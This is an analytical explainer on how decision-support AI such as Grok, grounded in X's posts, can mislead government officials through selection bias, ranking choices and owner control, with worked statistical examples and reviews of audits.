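# Epistemic risks of grounding decision-support AI in a single proprietary data feed

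## How an assistant that answers from one platform's posts works, and where officials use one

Decision-support AI is software that helps government officials find out what is happening and decide what to do about it. Much of it now runs on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Officials usually ask about events more recent than a model's training. Developers address this by grounding, which means making the model answer from documents supplied with the question instead of from what it learned in training. Officials then form beliefs based on those documents, often without reading them, so the choice of documents matters a great deal.

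An assistant can draw its documents from an agency's own files, the open web, a news wire or a feed. A feed is a continuous stream of posts or records that a system can search as they appear. It is proprietary when one company sets its content, ranking and terms of access. The leading example is X, the social network formerly called Twitter, together with Grok, an AI assistant that can search it. xAI owns and operates both, as Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta*.

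The worry is epistemic, meaning it concerns what officials believe and with what justification. A platform's posts leave out people who never post, the owner may rank some posts lower, and a hostile government may plant others. If an assistant draws mainly on those posts, each of these distortions can mislead officials with no second source to expose it. No public evidence shows that any government assistant runs mainly on one platform's posts today, but the parts of such a system exist, and governments have bought several of them.

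### From a question to ten posts

An assistant is usually grounded through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection and gives the best matches to the model, which then generates an answer. For example, an official on night duty might ask an assistant whether the garrison in a port city has mutinied.

Before anyone asks a question, the system indexes the collection. It cuts long documents into passages and stores an entry for each passage; a post is short enough to be one passage. The entry usually holds the passage's words and an embedding, which is a list of several hundred or more numbers. A separate neural network computes these numbers so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists.

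When the question arrives, a component called the retriever converts it into the same kind of list and scores every document against it. A common score is cosine similarity,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q is the question's list and d the document's. The value is close to 1 when the two lists point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. Keyword scoring is cruder and rewards posts that share the question's rarer words, here "garrison" and "mutinied". Many systems combine the two.

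Either way, the score measures whether a post is about the question, not whether it is true. A post affirming the mutiny and a post denying it get almost the same score because they share nearly all their words. A post about a quiet evening on the quay is some evidence against a mutiny, but it gets a low score because it never mentions the garrison.

The retriever then selects the k highest-scoring documents, called the top-k, and the model receives no others. Suppose k is ten and all ten posts say the garrison has mutinied. The system combines these posts with the official's question and an instruction to answer from the sources and cite them in a single text, the prompt. The model might then reply that multiple accounts on X report a mutiny at the garrison, with ten links attached. The links let the official find the posts but don't make the posts more credible.

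Grok's live search follows this textbook sequence, except that the model writes the searches itself. *X Search*, xAI's documentation for developers, describes a tool that can search by keyword or by meaning, or fetch a whole thread, and that developers can restrict to chosen accounts or dates. In xAI's worked example, a search of SpaceX's account over one month fetched 19 posts. xAI charges for each item fetched, which gives whoever pays a mild reason to keep the number low. The wording of a question can also influence the search, since a question containing the word "mutinied" will tend to produce searches for mutiny, whereas an analyst might have begun by asking what was happening in the city that night.

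Grok can also answer when its search finds no matching posts. Nous Research makes an AI agent that can call the same tool, and its guide *X (Twitter) Search* warns users about replies that the software flags as "degraded" because no post matched the user's filters and Grok answered without citations. An official who reads a fluent paragraph with no links may be reading text that isn't based on any retrieved post.

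### Why a live stream is not an archive

Somebody decided what went into a fixed archive, such as a ministry's diplomatic cables up to last Friday. The same search will return the same documents tomorrow, so a colleague can repeat it and check the conclusion. A live stream of posts doesn't guarantee that anyone chose its contents or that a search can be repeated with the same results.

Searches of a platform's posts tend to favour recent ones, and some can't reach older posts at all. X lets all developers search the last seven days, but only pay-per-use and enterprise customers can search the full archive, which goes back to 2006. An assistant limited to the past week would find tonight's ten posts about the garrison, but would miss that the same rumour spread last spring and was discredited the next morning. Grok's own search tool accepts start and end dates, so it can look back further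 than a week, but a person or the model has to specify the earlier dates.

A retriever over an archive typically ranks documents by little besides their text, but a platform can also use engagement signals, meaning counts of likes, reposts and replies. X's own search page, for example, offers a "Top" ordering that favours posts with high counts. If the assistant's ranking uses these counts, a post can reach the official because it excited people, and the ten posts in the prompt will be ones that had already spread.

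Authors may also delete posts they realise were wrong, and the platform may suspend an account and remove everything it posted. An official who asks at two in the morning and a colleague who asks at six can therefore receive different evidence, and the colleague may be unable to see what persuaded the official. Deletion helps by removing withdrawn falsehoods, but it also erases the record of how many people had repeated them.

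### Training data, retrieved data and the system prompt

Retrieval is the most visible way a platform's posts can shape an assistant's answers, but training can also do it. A model trained on those posts can absorb assumptions common among the people who write them, and no citation will show where those assumptions came from. Outsiders cannot tell how far this has happened with Grok. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave xAI a score of zero on disclosure of which of its products' usage data it trains on.

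The remaining route is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation and that users normally do not see. An operator can use it to make the model prefer posts to newspapers, to drop caveats, or to refuse a subject. (xAI has rewritten Grok's more than once, with visible results.)

In the port city, all three influences could favor the same answer. The model may have picked up in training the idea that this country's army is prone to revolt, the retriever supplies ten posts, and the system prompt asks for direct answers. The official sees only "yes" and cannot tell how much each influence contributed. This matters for fixing the system, because adding a second feed would change the retrieved data but not the model's training or the system prompt.

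A recent case shows that the routes can affect a chatbot's answers separately. The White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for federal services, on 29 September 2026. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that it runs on Google's Gemini models and on Grok, but answers from about 29,000 government websites and links to the official pages. When Associated Press reporters asked it about the 2020 election, it replied that official sources show no widespread fraud that changed the outcome. While President Trump was still speaking at the launch, it began to refuse "political questions". Neither the models' training nor 29,000 websites can plausibly have changed in that time, so the most likely explanation is a new instruction or a filter. The case also shows that the use of Grok in a government product is weak evidence of which feed the product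 uses, since Grok models here answer from official pages.

### What officials have been given

The largest deployment is GenAI.mil, a portal through which the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) offers commercial AI models to a workforce of about three million. It opened in December 2025 with Gemini. In *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the department said this version used RAG and was grounded in Google Search, which it said would make outputs reliable. Google's ranking is also proprietary, but the pages it ranks come from many publishers, most of which Google does not own.

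Later that month the US Department of War announced in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* that Grok would follow. It promised users "real-time global insights from the X platform" and, with them, "a decisive information advantage". On 22 December xAI used nearly the same words in *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), adding that the access would be "unique". Neither the department nor xAI explained whether "insights" meant raw posts, a summary of trends, or the search tool that Grok's ordinary customers have, and it could mean any of these.

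Grok for Government was planned for early 2026 but launched on 31 August under the brand Starshield AI. Elon Musk had merged xAI into SpaceX in February. The US Department of War's launch announcement, *Department of War Launches Starshield AI's Grok for Government on GenAI.mil*, listed selectable reasoning modes, customisable workspaces and reusable "playbooks". It gave supply-chain management and market research for acquisition staff as example uses. It did not mention X or any live search.

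Readers can infer little from the omission. The department may have dropped the feature, perhaps because a query sent to an outside service discloses what military staff are asking about, or it may equally have kept the feature and advertised other things. The company's general page for government customers, which now carries the name SpaceXSI, still lists real-time search "across the web, X, and news sources". But that page is undated and describes the product for agencies at large, so it doesn't establish whether GenAI.mil has the feature. As of early December 2026, no public statement from the department or the company settles the question.

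The department has certified the security of Grok for Government at Impact Level 5, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* as the highest authorisation for environments that store sensitive but unclassified data. This accreditation covers the environment and the information the tool may handle, but it has no bearing on which model is more accurate, as eWeek points out in *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform*.

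Grok is not the only choice on the portal. A military version of ChatGPT arrived on the same day, and the Air Force Personnel Center, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, told staff that they could now get "a first, second and third opinion". That is an advantage over a single-vendor system, though how much the opinions add depends on where each model gets its documents. Most of the work is also unlike the port city example. The portal has 1.7 million users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, cites a person familiar with uses at OpenAI who described most military work as unclassified, routine and document-heavy, in areas such as personnel, logistics and contracting.

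Outside the military, the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal giving federal agencies access to Grok for $0.42 per organisation. The reseller Carahsoft markets it to them as "integrated with real-time data from X" and fit for "mission-critical tasks". However, a Reuters report republished by MyJoyOnline describes low usage across the federal government. It also cites figures from the monitoring firm Netskope showing that 2 in every 1,000 corporate users use Grok, down from a peak of 5.

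### The Maven declaration

The US military uses Grok, according to a sworn declaration filed in a lawsuit over air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI over gas turbines that it says run without permits at the data centres behind Grok. On 15 June 2026 the Justice Department moved to dismiss the case and filed the declaration, by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley said that Grok is deployed in Maven Smart Systems, the software of the military's AI-assisted targeting programme, to support "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". Users of that software process nearly two billion tokens (fragments of words) a day on the top-secret network, which Stanley equated to about 1.5 billion words. Terrill (2026) quotes the declaration in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* and notes that Stanley did not elaborate on how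 operators used Grok in combat.

Accounts of the declaration differ over what "enabled" American forces to hit 2,000 targets with over 2,000 munitions in the first four days of combat in Iran. Agence France-Presse, in a story Space War carried as *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, attributes the strikes to Maven Smart Systems. In the memorandum filed with the US Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), government lawyers wrote that Grok enabled the strikes "through" Maven. The news site Common Dreams attributes them to the Grok model itself.

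AFP's reading seems the safest. The government filed the declaration to persuade a court that cutting Grok's power supply would damage national defence, so it had a reason to put Grok's share of the work as high as the facts allowed. AFP also reports that Maven first ran on Anthropic's Claude model, and that in March the government acknowledged still using Claude in the war with Iran. How the work was divided between the two models is not public.

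None of these accounts mentions posts from X. A top-secret network has no direct connection to the public internet, so a model on one could read posts only if someone had arranged to copy them across. The declaration is good evidence that the military relies on Grok for serious work, but it is no evidence that posts from X influenced the choice of any target.

### The case for a live feed

Officials were using alerts based on Twitter posts years before anyone connected a language model to the platform. Dataminr, a New York company founded in 2009, had access to the full stream of public tweets. Its software looked for unusual clusters of posts and sent short alerts to newsrooms, financial firms and government agencies. In May 2016 the Wall Street Journal reported that Twitter had made Dataminr stop serving US intelligence agencies, an early sign of how much such a service depends on the platform's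 terms.

An alert arrives unprompted and indicates roughly that something may be happening in a certain place, which leaves the analyst to look at the posts. An assistant answers the official's question in finished prose, so the official can stop there without reading the posts.

People pay for such feeds because they are fast and carry some information that is available nowhere else. When American helicopters arrived in Abbottabad in 2011 to raid Osama bin Laden's compound, a local IT consultant named Sohaib Athar complained about the noise on Twitter, hours before President Obama announced the raid. His real-time eyewitness report was true, but neither he nor his readers could interpret it because they did not know what was happening.

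Paul Earle and colleagues at the US Geological Survey built a detector that watched Twitter for sudden bursts of the word "earthquake" in several languages. They reported in 2011 that it had detected 48 earthquakes in five months, with two false alarms. About three quarters of the detections came within two minutes of the shock, faster than instruments could manage in poorly monitored regions. The Survey's catalogue listed 5,175 earthquakes over the same months, so the detector missed nearly all those that people did not feel. Earle's team could count the misses and false alarms because seismometers had recorded the earthquakes independently, but no instrument provides a comparable record of mutinies.

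The other strong argument is that ministries, armies and heads of government often announce things on X before they announce them anywhere else. If the commander of the port garrison posts that the troops remain loyal, the post is the primary source for what the commander claims, and better than a newspaper's paraphrase. But the coverage is partial. President Trump posts mainly on Truth Social, so a search of X would find those statements only where somebody had copied them over.

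The value of speed depends on the decision. Suppose the official's ministry has staff in the port city. Let C be the harm from moving them out, L the harm from leaving them there during a mutiny, and p the probability that the mutiny is real. Moving them is the better choice when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p exceeds C/L. If being caught is twenty times as bad as an unnecessary move, the threshold is 5 per cent. Ten posts that raise the probability from 1 per cent to 10 per cent are then reason enough to act at once, and waiting six hours for confirmation would be a mistake. The official would need a probability many times higher to recognise the mutineers as the new authority or to send ships. Whether ten posts can raise it that far depends on who in the city posted and who didn't.

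## Who posts, who does not, and what the stream leaves out

Suppose a resident of the port city sees soldiers leaving their barracks with their weapons. For the official's assistant to pick this up, the resident must be able to reach X, have an account, decide to post about the soldiers, and write something that the search returns. Most residents will not meet all of these conditions. Their absence is harmful when it causes selection bias, which is error that arises because who or what enters the data is related to the quantity someone wants to estimate. For example, if the garrison's supporters are more afraid to post than its opponents, the posts will understate its support, however many there are. If residents were missing at random, their absence would do little harm, because the remaining posts would still resemble the city.

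### Who can reach the platform

China, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia and Turkmenistan all block X, according to a March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *Censorship of X*. Several of these are probably among the countries foreign ministries ask about most. Some people there post anyway through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises where a connection comes from. In China, state media and large companies use X through a government-approved VPN. A search for posts from inside China will therefore mostly find posts by the government and by people prepared to evade its controls.

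Governments also tend to impose blocks when posts would be most useful. Volunteers' connection tests in Yachmeneva and Xynou's *Pakistan blocked Twitter/X* (2025) show that Pakistan blocked X from 17 February 2024, nine days after a disputed election, until 7 May 2025. In Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro ordered a ten-day suspension in August 2024 during protests over the presidential election, and The Truth International reported that it continued after the ten days were up. In Iran, all internet traffic fell to almost nothing on the evening of 8 January 2026, the twelfth day of widespread protests, according to the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns*. Posts from Iranian cities would have nearly stopped that night, much as if everyone had gone home, and an analyst would have needed network measurements to tell the difference.

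### Who has an account, and who writes

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults in the first half of 2026 and found that 18 per cent use X, down from 21 per cent a year earlier. The newer figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the fall is probably real but may be small. Adults under 30 are more likely to use X than those aged 65 and over (31 per cent against 7 per cent), and men are more likely to use it than women (23 per cent against 14 per cent). Graduates and people on high incomes are also more likely to use it. Use looks balanced by party, at 20 per cent of Republicans and 19 per cent of Democrats.

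That balance is among all X users, including those who only read. In 2021 Pew found that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 per cent of all tweets by American adults. If the same held today, about 4.5 per cent of American adults would be writing nearly everything that American adults post on X. The count predates Elon Musk's purchase of the company, so the present share may differ, but it would have to be far lower for the posts to represent X's users, let alone the public.

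Some people post on platforms other than X. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025) reports that 8 per cent of US adults use Threads, 4 per cent use Bluesky and 3 per cent use Truth Social. Threads may have reached 400 million monthly users worldwide that summer, according to Engadget's *The most popular social media platform among US adults isn't Instagram*, so its reach in America is a poor guide to its reach in other countries. Use of some of these platforms differs by party. In 2026, 7 per cent of Republicans used Truth Social, compared with 1 per cent of Democrats. When people change platform for political reasons, the mix of opinions on the old platform shifts even though nobody has changed their mind. An assistant that compares this year's posts on X with last year's could easily report such a departure as a swing in public opinion.

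Who posts also depends on the subject. Soldiers in the port city may lose their phones on entering the barracks, and their families have reasons to keep quiet, while exiles can write about the garrison without risk. The retriever can seldom tell these people apart, because few posts carry a location. Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues (2013), in *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, obtained all 1,280,344 tweets that matched a search about Syria over four weeks in the winter of 2011–12, and only about 1.5 per cent had a geographical tag. Ten posts about a mutiny might therefore come from ten residents, or from people abroad who have just read about it.

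### What the interface returns

Software fetches posts through an application programming interface (API), which may not return every matching post. X says its site's search fetches 440 candidate posts from an index, then re-ranks and filters them. If 20,000 posts mention the garrison, that search fetches about 2 per cent of them, and a ranking that the owner controls determines which ten come first. Grok's search tool may work differently.

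Obscure posts may also disappear from search sooner. *X search stops showing older posts* (2026) describes a test that one user ran on one account. Posts with no likes dropped out of the results once they were seven days old, while posts with no reposts or no replies stayed. If that holds across X, search loses posts by people with few followers first, and many eyewitnesses have few followers. Deletion removes other posts entirely. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) recounts how the researcher Arkaitz Zubiaga collected 30 sets of tweets between 2012 and 2016 and tried to fetch them again in 2016. More than 30 per cent of some sets had gone, although the text of the remaining tweets was still representative.

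Researchers could once measure what an interface left out, because Twitter sold the Firehose, a stream of every public tweet. Morstatter and colleagues ran their Syria search on the Firehose and on a free interface at the same time. The free interface returned 528,592 tweets and captured, on average, 43.5 per cent of each day's matching tweets. Its coverage fell when more people were tweeting about Syria, because Twitter capped free results at 1 per cent of all traffic. An official using it to follow a crisis would have seen a smaller share of the posts as the crisis grew.

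The missing tweets also did not look like a random subset. Random samples of the same size, which the team drew from the Firehose, identified the ten most common hashtags well. The free interface often got them wrong, and on some days its ranking ran opposite to the true one. On an average day it also found only four of the ten users retweeted by the most people. It did much better on long lists of hashtags, and *Variation across Scales* (2020) later found that Twitter's sampling had little effect on simple counts of tweets per user or per hashtag. Short lists were the least reliable, which is a problem for a system that passes ten posts to a model.

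Twitter also gave away a 1 per cent sample of all tweets. *When is it Biased?* (2014) compared it with the full stream and judged it random. But Twitter selected tweets by the millisecond at which they reached its servers, and outsiders could learn to time their tweets to be selected. In *Twitter’s tampered samples*, Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter (2019) explain how they raised a tweet's chance of selection from 1 per cent to as much as 80. At that rate, 125 tweets could add as many tweets to the sample as 10,000 ordinary ones. Shortly before the 2016 US election, they sent 2,000 tweets tagged #trump from 100 accounts. The sample included 1,222 of them, enough to quadruple the apparent activity on one of the busiest hashtags in the world. Anyone relying on the sample would have needed a second source to notice the manipulation.

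These interfaces are gone, and nobody has shown that Grok's search has the same faults, but outsiders now have fewer ways to check. X charges most developers by the post instead of selling them monthly plans at $200 and $5,000 (Duong, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, 2026). It caps these customers at 3 million posts a month unless they buy an enterprise contract. In 2013, Twitter users were already writing 400 million tweets a day, or 3 million about every eleven minutes.

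European law may give researchers better access to X's data. The EU's Digital Services Act entitles qualified researchers to a large platform's public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the act, €40 million of it over researchers' access. Under the plan described in the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months from July 2026 to give eligible researchers free access and to stop forbidding them to collect public posts by automated means. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient. X is also asking an EU court to annul the case, and in September the US government backed that request, as Cook and Chan report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

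Free access to data may still be incomplete. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe recording every post that Instagram and TikTok showed to dummy accounts around two elections, then requesting the same posts through the platforms' official research interfaces. Instagram's interface excluded 49 per cent of the posts because the accounts that published them had too few followers. Between 18 and 23 per cent of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about double for political content. X has promised "appropriate volumes of data", which would permit similar gaps.

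### Why volume does not cure the bias

It's tempting to think that millions of posts must make up for all this. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how far they can. Take a yes-or-no question. Give each person in the population a value G, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a value R, which is 1 if the person is in the data and 0 if not. Let f be the share of the population in the data. The average of G among people in the data then differs from the average in the whole population by the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance is a correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f leaves

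error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of G, a measure of how divided the population is. This is exact algebra. It assumes nothing about how people came to be in the data, only that they report their answers truthfully.

Suppose that a country of 28 million people divides evenly on a yes-or-no question, that 2 million of them post about it, and that the correlation between posting and answering yes is 0.05. The fraction who post, f, is 1/14, so (1 − f)/f is 13. The standard deviation of the answers, σ, is 0.5. The error is therefore 0.05 × √13 × 0.5, or about 0.09, so the posts show about 59 per cent in favour when the true figure is 50 per cent. A random sample of about 31 people would typically have an error of the same size.

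A correlation of 0.05 is small and reflects an unremarkable difference in behaviour, with 8.4 per cent of the people who would answer yes posting about the question, compared with 5.9 per cent of the others. But an analyst who treated the 2 million posters as a random sample would report 59 per cent with a margin of error of 0.07 percentage points. Doubling the number of posters without changing the correlation would reduce the error only to 6 points, whereas halving the correlation would reduce it to 4.5. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) similarly concludes that adding more data collected without a sampling plan is a very inefficient remedy for bad sampling.

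The example makes a feed look more reliable than it is. It counts each poster once, whereas someone who posts fifty times appears in a feed fifty times. It also assumes the analyst reads every post. An assistant that read posts from only ten of the 2 million people, even ten picked at random, would typically miss the posters' own average by about another 16 points.

No one can calculate ρ from the posts either, because everyone in the data has an R of 1, and a correlation needs some people whose R is 0. An assistant that had read every post on X would still need an outside measurement, such as an election result or an official count, to learn how far off the answer was.

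### What happened when someone could check

Meng used the result of the 2016 US presidential election to estimate that, in a large online survey before the vote, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. That was enough to make 2.3 million such responses, 1 per cent of eligible voters, about as accurate as a random sample of 400. But this correlation is a tenth the size of the one in the example above. At 0.005, the estimate from the 2 million posters would be off by less than a percentage point, and the feed would be an excellent guide to opinion. The feed's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how large the correlation is on a real platform.

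The closest evidence comes from surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose. One survey recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week. In April 2021 its estimate of uptake was only about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people, and by mid-May it was 17 percentage points too high. The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses a wave, was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people run by the polling firm Ipsos for the news site Axios was off by 4.2 points, and its margins of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

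By Meng's identity, the correlation in the Facebook survey was only about 0.01, but the survey reached roughly one adult in a thousand, and correlations with such a rare event can't be large. With true uptake near 60 per cent, and if selection explains the whole error, vaccinated adults were about twice as likely as unvaccinated ones to end up in the data. That is a larger gap than in the 28-million example, where people who would answer yes are only 1.4 times as likely to post as those who would answer no. A correlation of 0.05 for a platform with many posters is therefore not an extreme assumption, though nobody has measured it for X.

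Survey designers can partly correct for uneven response by asking respondents their age, sex and education and giving more weight to groups with too few responses. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues found that this explained some but not all of the error. Posts seldom come with the poster's age or level of education, so an assistant that relies on a feed has little information to weight by.

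*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the Facebook survey's side, objected that the correlation captures only some kinds of survey error and doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The second point matters for officials, who often care more about change than about levels. A feed with a constant bias can correctly show that support is rising even if it misstates the level. But the big surveys' bias was not constant, and their errors grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 points in May. On X, the bias is likely to be least stable in a crisis, when governments cut internet connections and frightened people stop posting.

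### Finding an event and measuring an opinion

Detecting an earthquake doesn't require a representative sample of the population, which is why the US Geological Survey's detector could work from tweets alone. In Japan, where Twitter was popular early, *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo, 2010) reported a detection rate of 96 per cent for earthquakes at or above level 3 on the national intensity scale, which most people indoors can feel. The people tweeting were younger than their neighbours, but that didn't matter for this purpose.

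The arithmetic differs from Meng's. If m people witness an event and each posts about it with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one post is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If 500 people witness an event and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of posting about it, the chance that at least one posts is over 99 per cent. Meng's identity applies to averages, so it doesn't cover whether anyone saw the event, which is a maximum over the population. Meng notes that defining an equivalent measure of data quality for maxima is an open problem.

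This is a good answer to the objection that unrepresentative feeds are useless, but it depends heavily on q, each witness's chance of posting. If fear and a jammed network reduce q to one in 10,000, the chance of any post falls to about 5 per cent. The official can't read much into silence without some idea of q, and q tends to be lowest where a government has the most to hide.

False reports cause the other difficulty. If one in 100,000 of the country's 2 million posters mistakes something else for a mutiny or invents one, there will be 20 false reports, and the assistant reads only 10 posts. A hostile government could add more. Earthquake detectors mostly avoid this problem because thousands of people feel the same shock within a minute, and mistaken posts rarely cluster so tightly. Mutinies have few direct witnesses, and rumours about them do arrive in clusters. One good witness is enough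 to establish that a mutiny happened, but the official still has to work out which posts came from that witness.

The official's questions therefore need different things from the feed:

| Question | Kind | What the posts must supply | What silence indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has there been an explosion at the port? | Detection, many witnesses | One account that checks out | Probably no explosion, if the network is working |
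| Has the garrison mutinied? | Detection, few witnesses | One account from someone placed to see | Very little |
| Has the ministry announced a curfew? | Looking up a statement | The ministry's own post | No announcement on X |
| Do most residents support the mutineers? | Estimation | A representative sample, or a bias of known size | Nothing about opinion |
| Is support growing? | Estimating a change | A bias that stays constant | Perhaps only that people have stopped posting |
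| Is the rest of the country calm? | Establishing an absence | Witnesses free to post in every region | Calm or a blackout |

Conversations move easily from a question in one row to a question in another. An official who has just learned from ten posts that the garrison has probably mutinied may well ask next whether the public supports the mutiny. Somebody has already asked Grok a similar question about opinion in Venezuela. The assistant can answer both of the official's questions from the same posts in the same confident prose. A survey of 1,000 people chosen at random would typically estimate public support to within about 1.6 percentage points. An official who can't commission one should treat the posts as evidence of what some people are saying and the level of support as unknown.

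## What the platform's owner can change

Posts from the port city reach the official only through systems that Elon Musk's SpaceX controls. SpaceX staff can influence which posts exist, which ones Grok finds and how Grok writes about them.

Such influence isn't always deliberate. Somebody may alter the system to favour certain answers, which is steering, but a ranking built to hold people's attention or a mistake in the code can favour the same posts. The official ends up equally wrong about the garrison in each case. The remedy depends on the cause, because a company will usually fix a mistake once users report it but has less reason to change a ranking that makes money or a preference that its owner holds.

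### The owner's levers

The owner can act at seven points between a resident's post and the official's answer:

| Lever | What it does to an answer | Can an outside user detect its use? |
|---|---|---|
| Who may post | Adds or removes witnesses | Bans are visible, but not the posts they prevented |
| What X removes or hides | Takes posts out of circulation | Authors can check their own posts, but readers can't check what they missed |
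| How X ranks posts | Decides which posts spread and collect likes | Only by comparing very many posts |
| What the search returns, and to whom | Decides which posts reach the model | Partly, by running one search from several accounts |
| The system prompt | Tells the model which sources to prefer or distrust | Only if the company publishes it or the model reveals it |
| Further training, or a different model | Changes what the model assumes | Repeated tests can show a change, but not its cause |
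| A reference work the owner supplies | Provides background that the model may treat as settled | Yes, when the answer cites it |

Musk used his power over accounts soon after buying Twitter in late 2022. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, writes that the company reinstated banned accounts, some with ties to extremist movements, and suspended some journalists. These changes were publicly visible, but there is no way to know what the suspended journalists would have posted.

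X can also leave a post up but show it to few people. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes an August 2026 update that lets users check their own content for restrictions. A resident of the port city could use it to learn that X had restricted their post about the barracks, but the official, who never saw the post, would not know to ask about it.

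The owner can also change which model a product uses. In October 2026 Musk announced that a product called Grok Bot would use other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). An agency that had tested such a product in September might have been relying on a different model by November. The owner can change the training data as well. In 2025 Musk promised to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors" (quoted in a letter to President Trump from House Judiciary Democrats, 2026), and said that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes and that assistants can cite like any other website.

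### How a ranking favours some posts

X's For You feed mixes posts from accounts that a user follows with posts from accounts that the user doesn't. It ranks each post by a score,

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ,

where each p is the predicted probability that the user will react in a certain way, such as liking the post or replying to it, and each w is the weight X gives that reaction. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, list weights from 2023 of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In the weights that X published in August 2026, a reply counts for only 5.

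Changing one weight can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose X's model predicts that 30 per cent of viewers will like a rumour about the mutiny, 10 per cent will repost it and 1 per cent will reply. For a resident's cautious account of what happened at the barracks, it predicts 5, 2 and 3 per cent. Under the 2023 weights, the rumour scores 0.385 and the resident's account scores 0.45. If the reply weight falls to 5 and the other two weights stay the same, the rumour scores 0.30 and the resident's account about 0.20. Somebody scrolling through the feed would have no sign that the weight had changed.

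This doesn't mean X cut the weight to promote rumours. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm and simulated it on posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between posts linking to low-credibility sites and posts linking to more credible ones, and sometimes widened it. They attribute this to the algorithm adding up the expected engagement, which lets many expected likes make up for a lack of replies. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of engagement with low-credibility posts and 46 per cent with high-credibility ones. In the simulation, X could narrow the gap without losing engagement by holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations. The study measured the credibility of linked websites, so it doesn't cover eyewitness posts without links. But it plausibly explains how a commercial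 incentive can distort a feed without anyone intending it.

The ranking code also contains rules that could affect an unknown witness. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the 615,000 lines of code that X released in 2025. By default, if the viewer didn't follow the account that posted a reply, the code multiplied the reply's score by 0.75 twice, leaving 56 per cent of the original score. A resident who answered an exile's post with "I live opposite the barracks and they're asleep" would have been at that disadvantage among viewers who didn't follow them, unless X had changed the default.

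### What audits of the feed have found

X also offers a Following feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows in chronological order. Researchers can use it as a baseline when studying the For You feed.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American X users to stay on either the chronological or the algorithmic feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Their main sample was 4,965 people. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view President Zelensky of Ukraine positively. Overall, their attitudes to policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, a small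 effect. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following accounts they had found through it.

The change in content was larger. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one, while the liberal share was 32 per cent in the first and 33 per cent in the second. Posts by news organisations made up 27 per cent of the chronological feed but only 11 per cent of the algorithmic one. For an official trying to find out what happened in a port city, losing more than half the news reports is probably worse than the political tilt.

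A single set of results would give an official only weak evidence of such a change, even if just one of ten posts came from a news organisation. If news organisations write 27 per cent of posts, ten posts drawn at random will include at most one of theirs about 20 per cent of the time. If they write 11 per cent, that rises to about 70 per cent.

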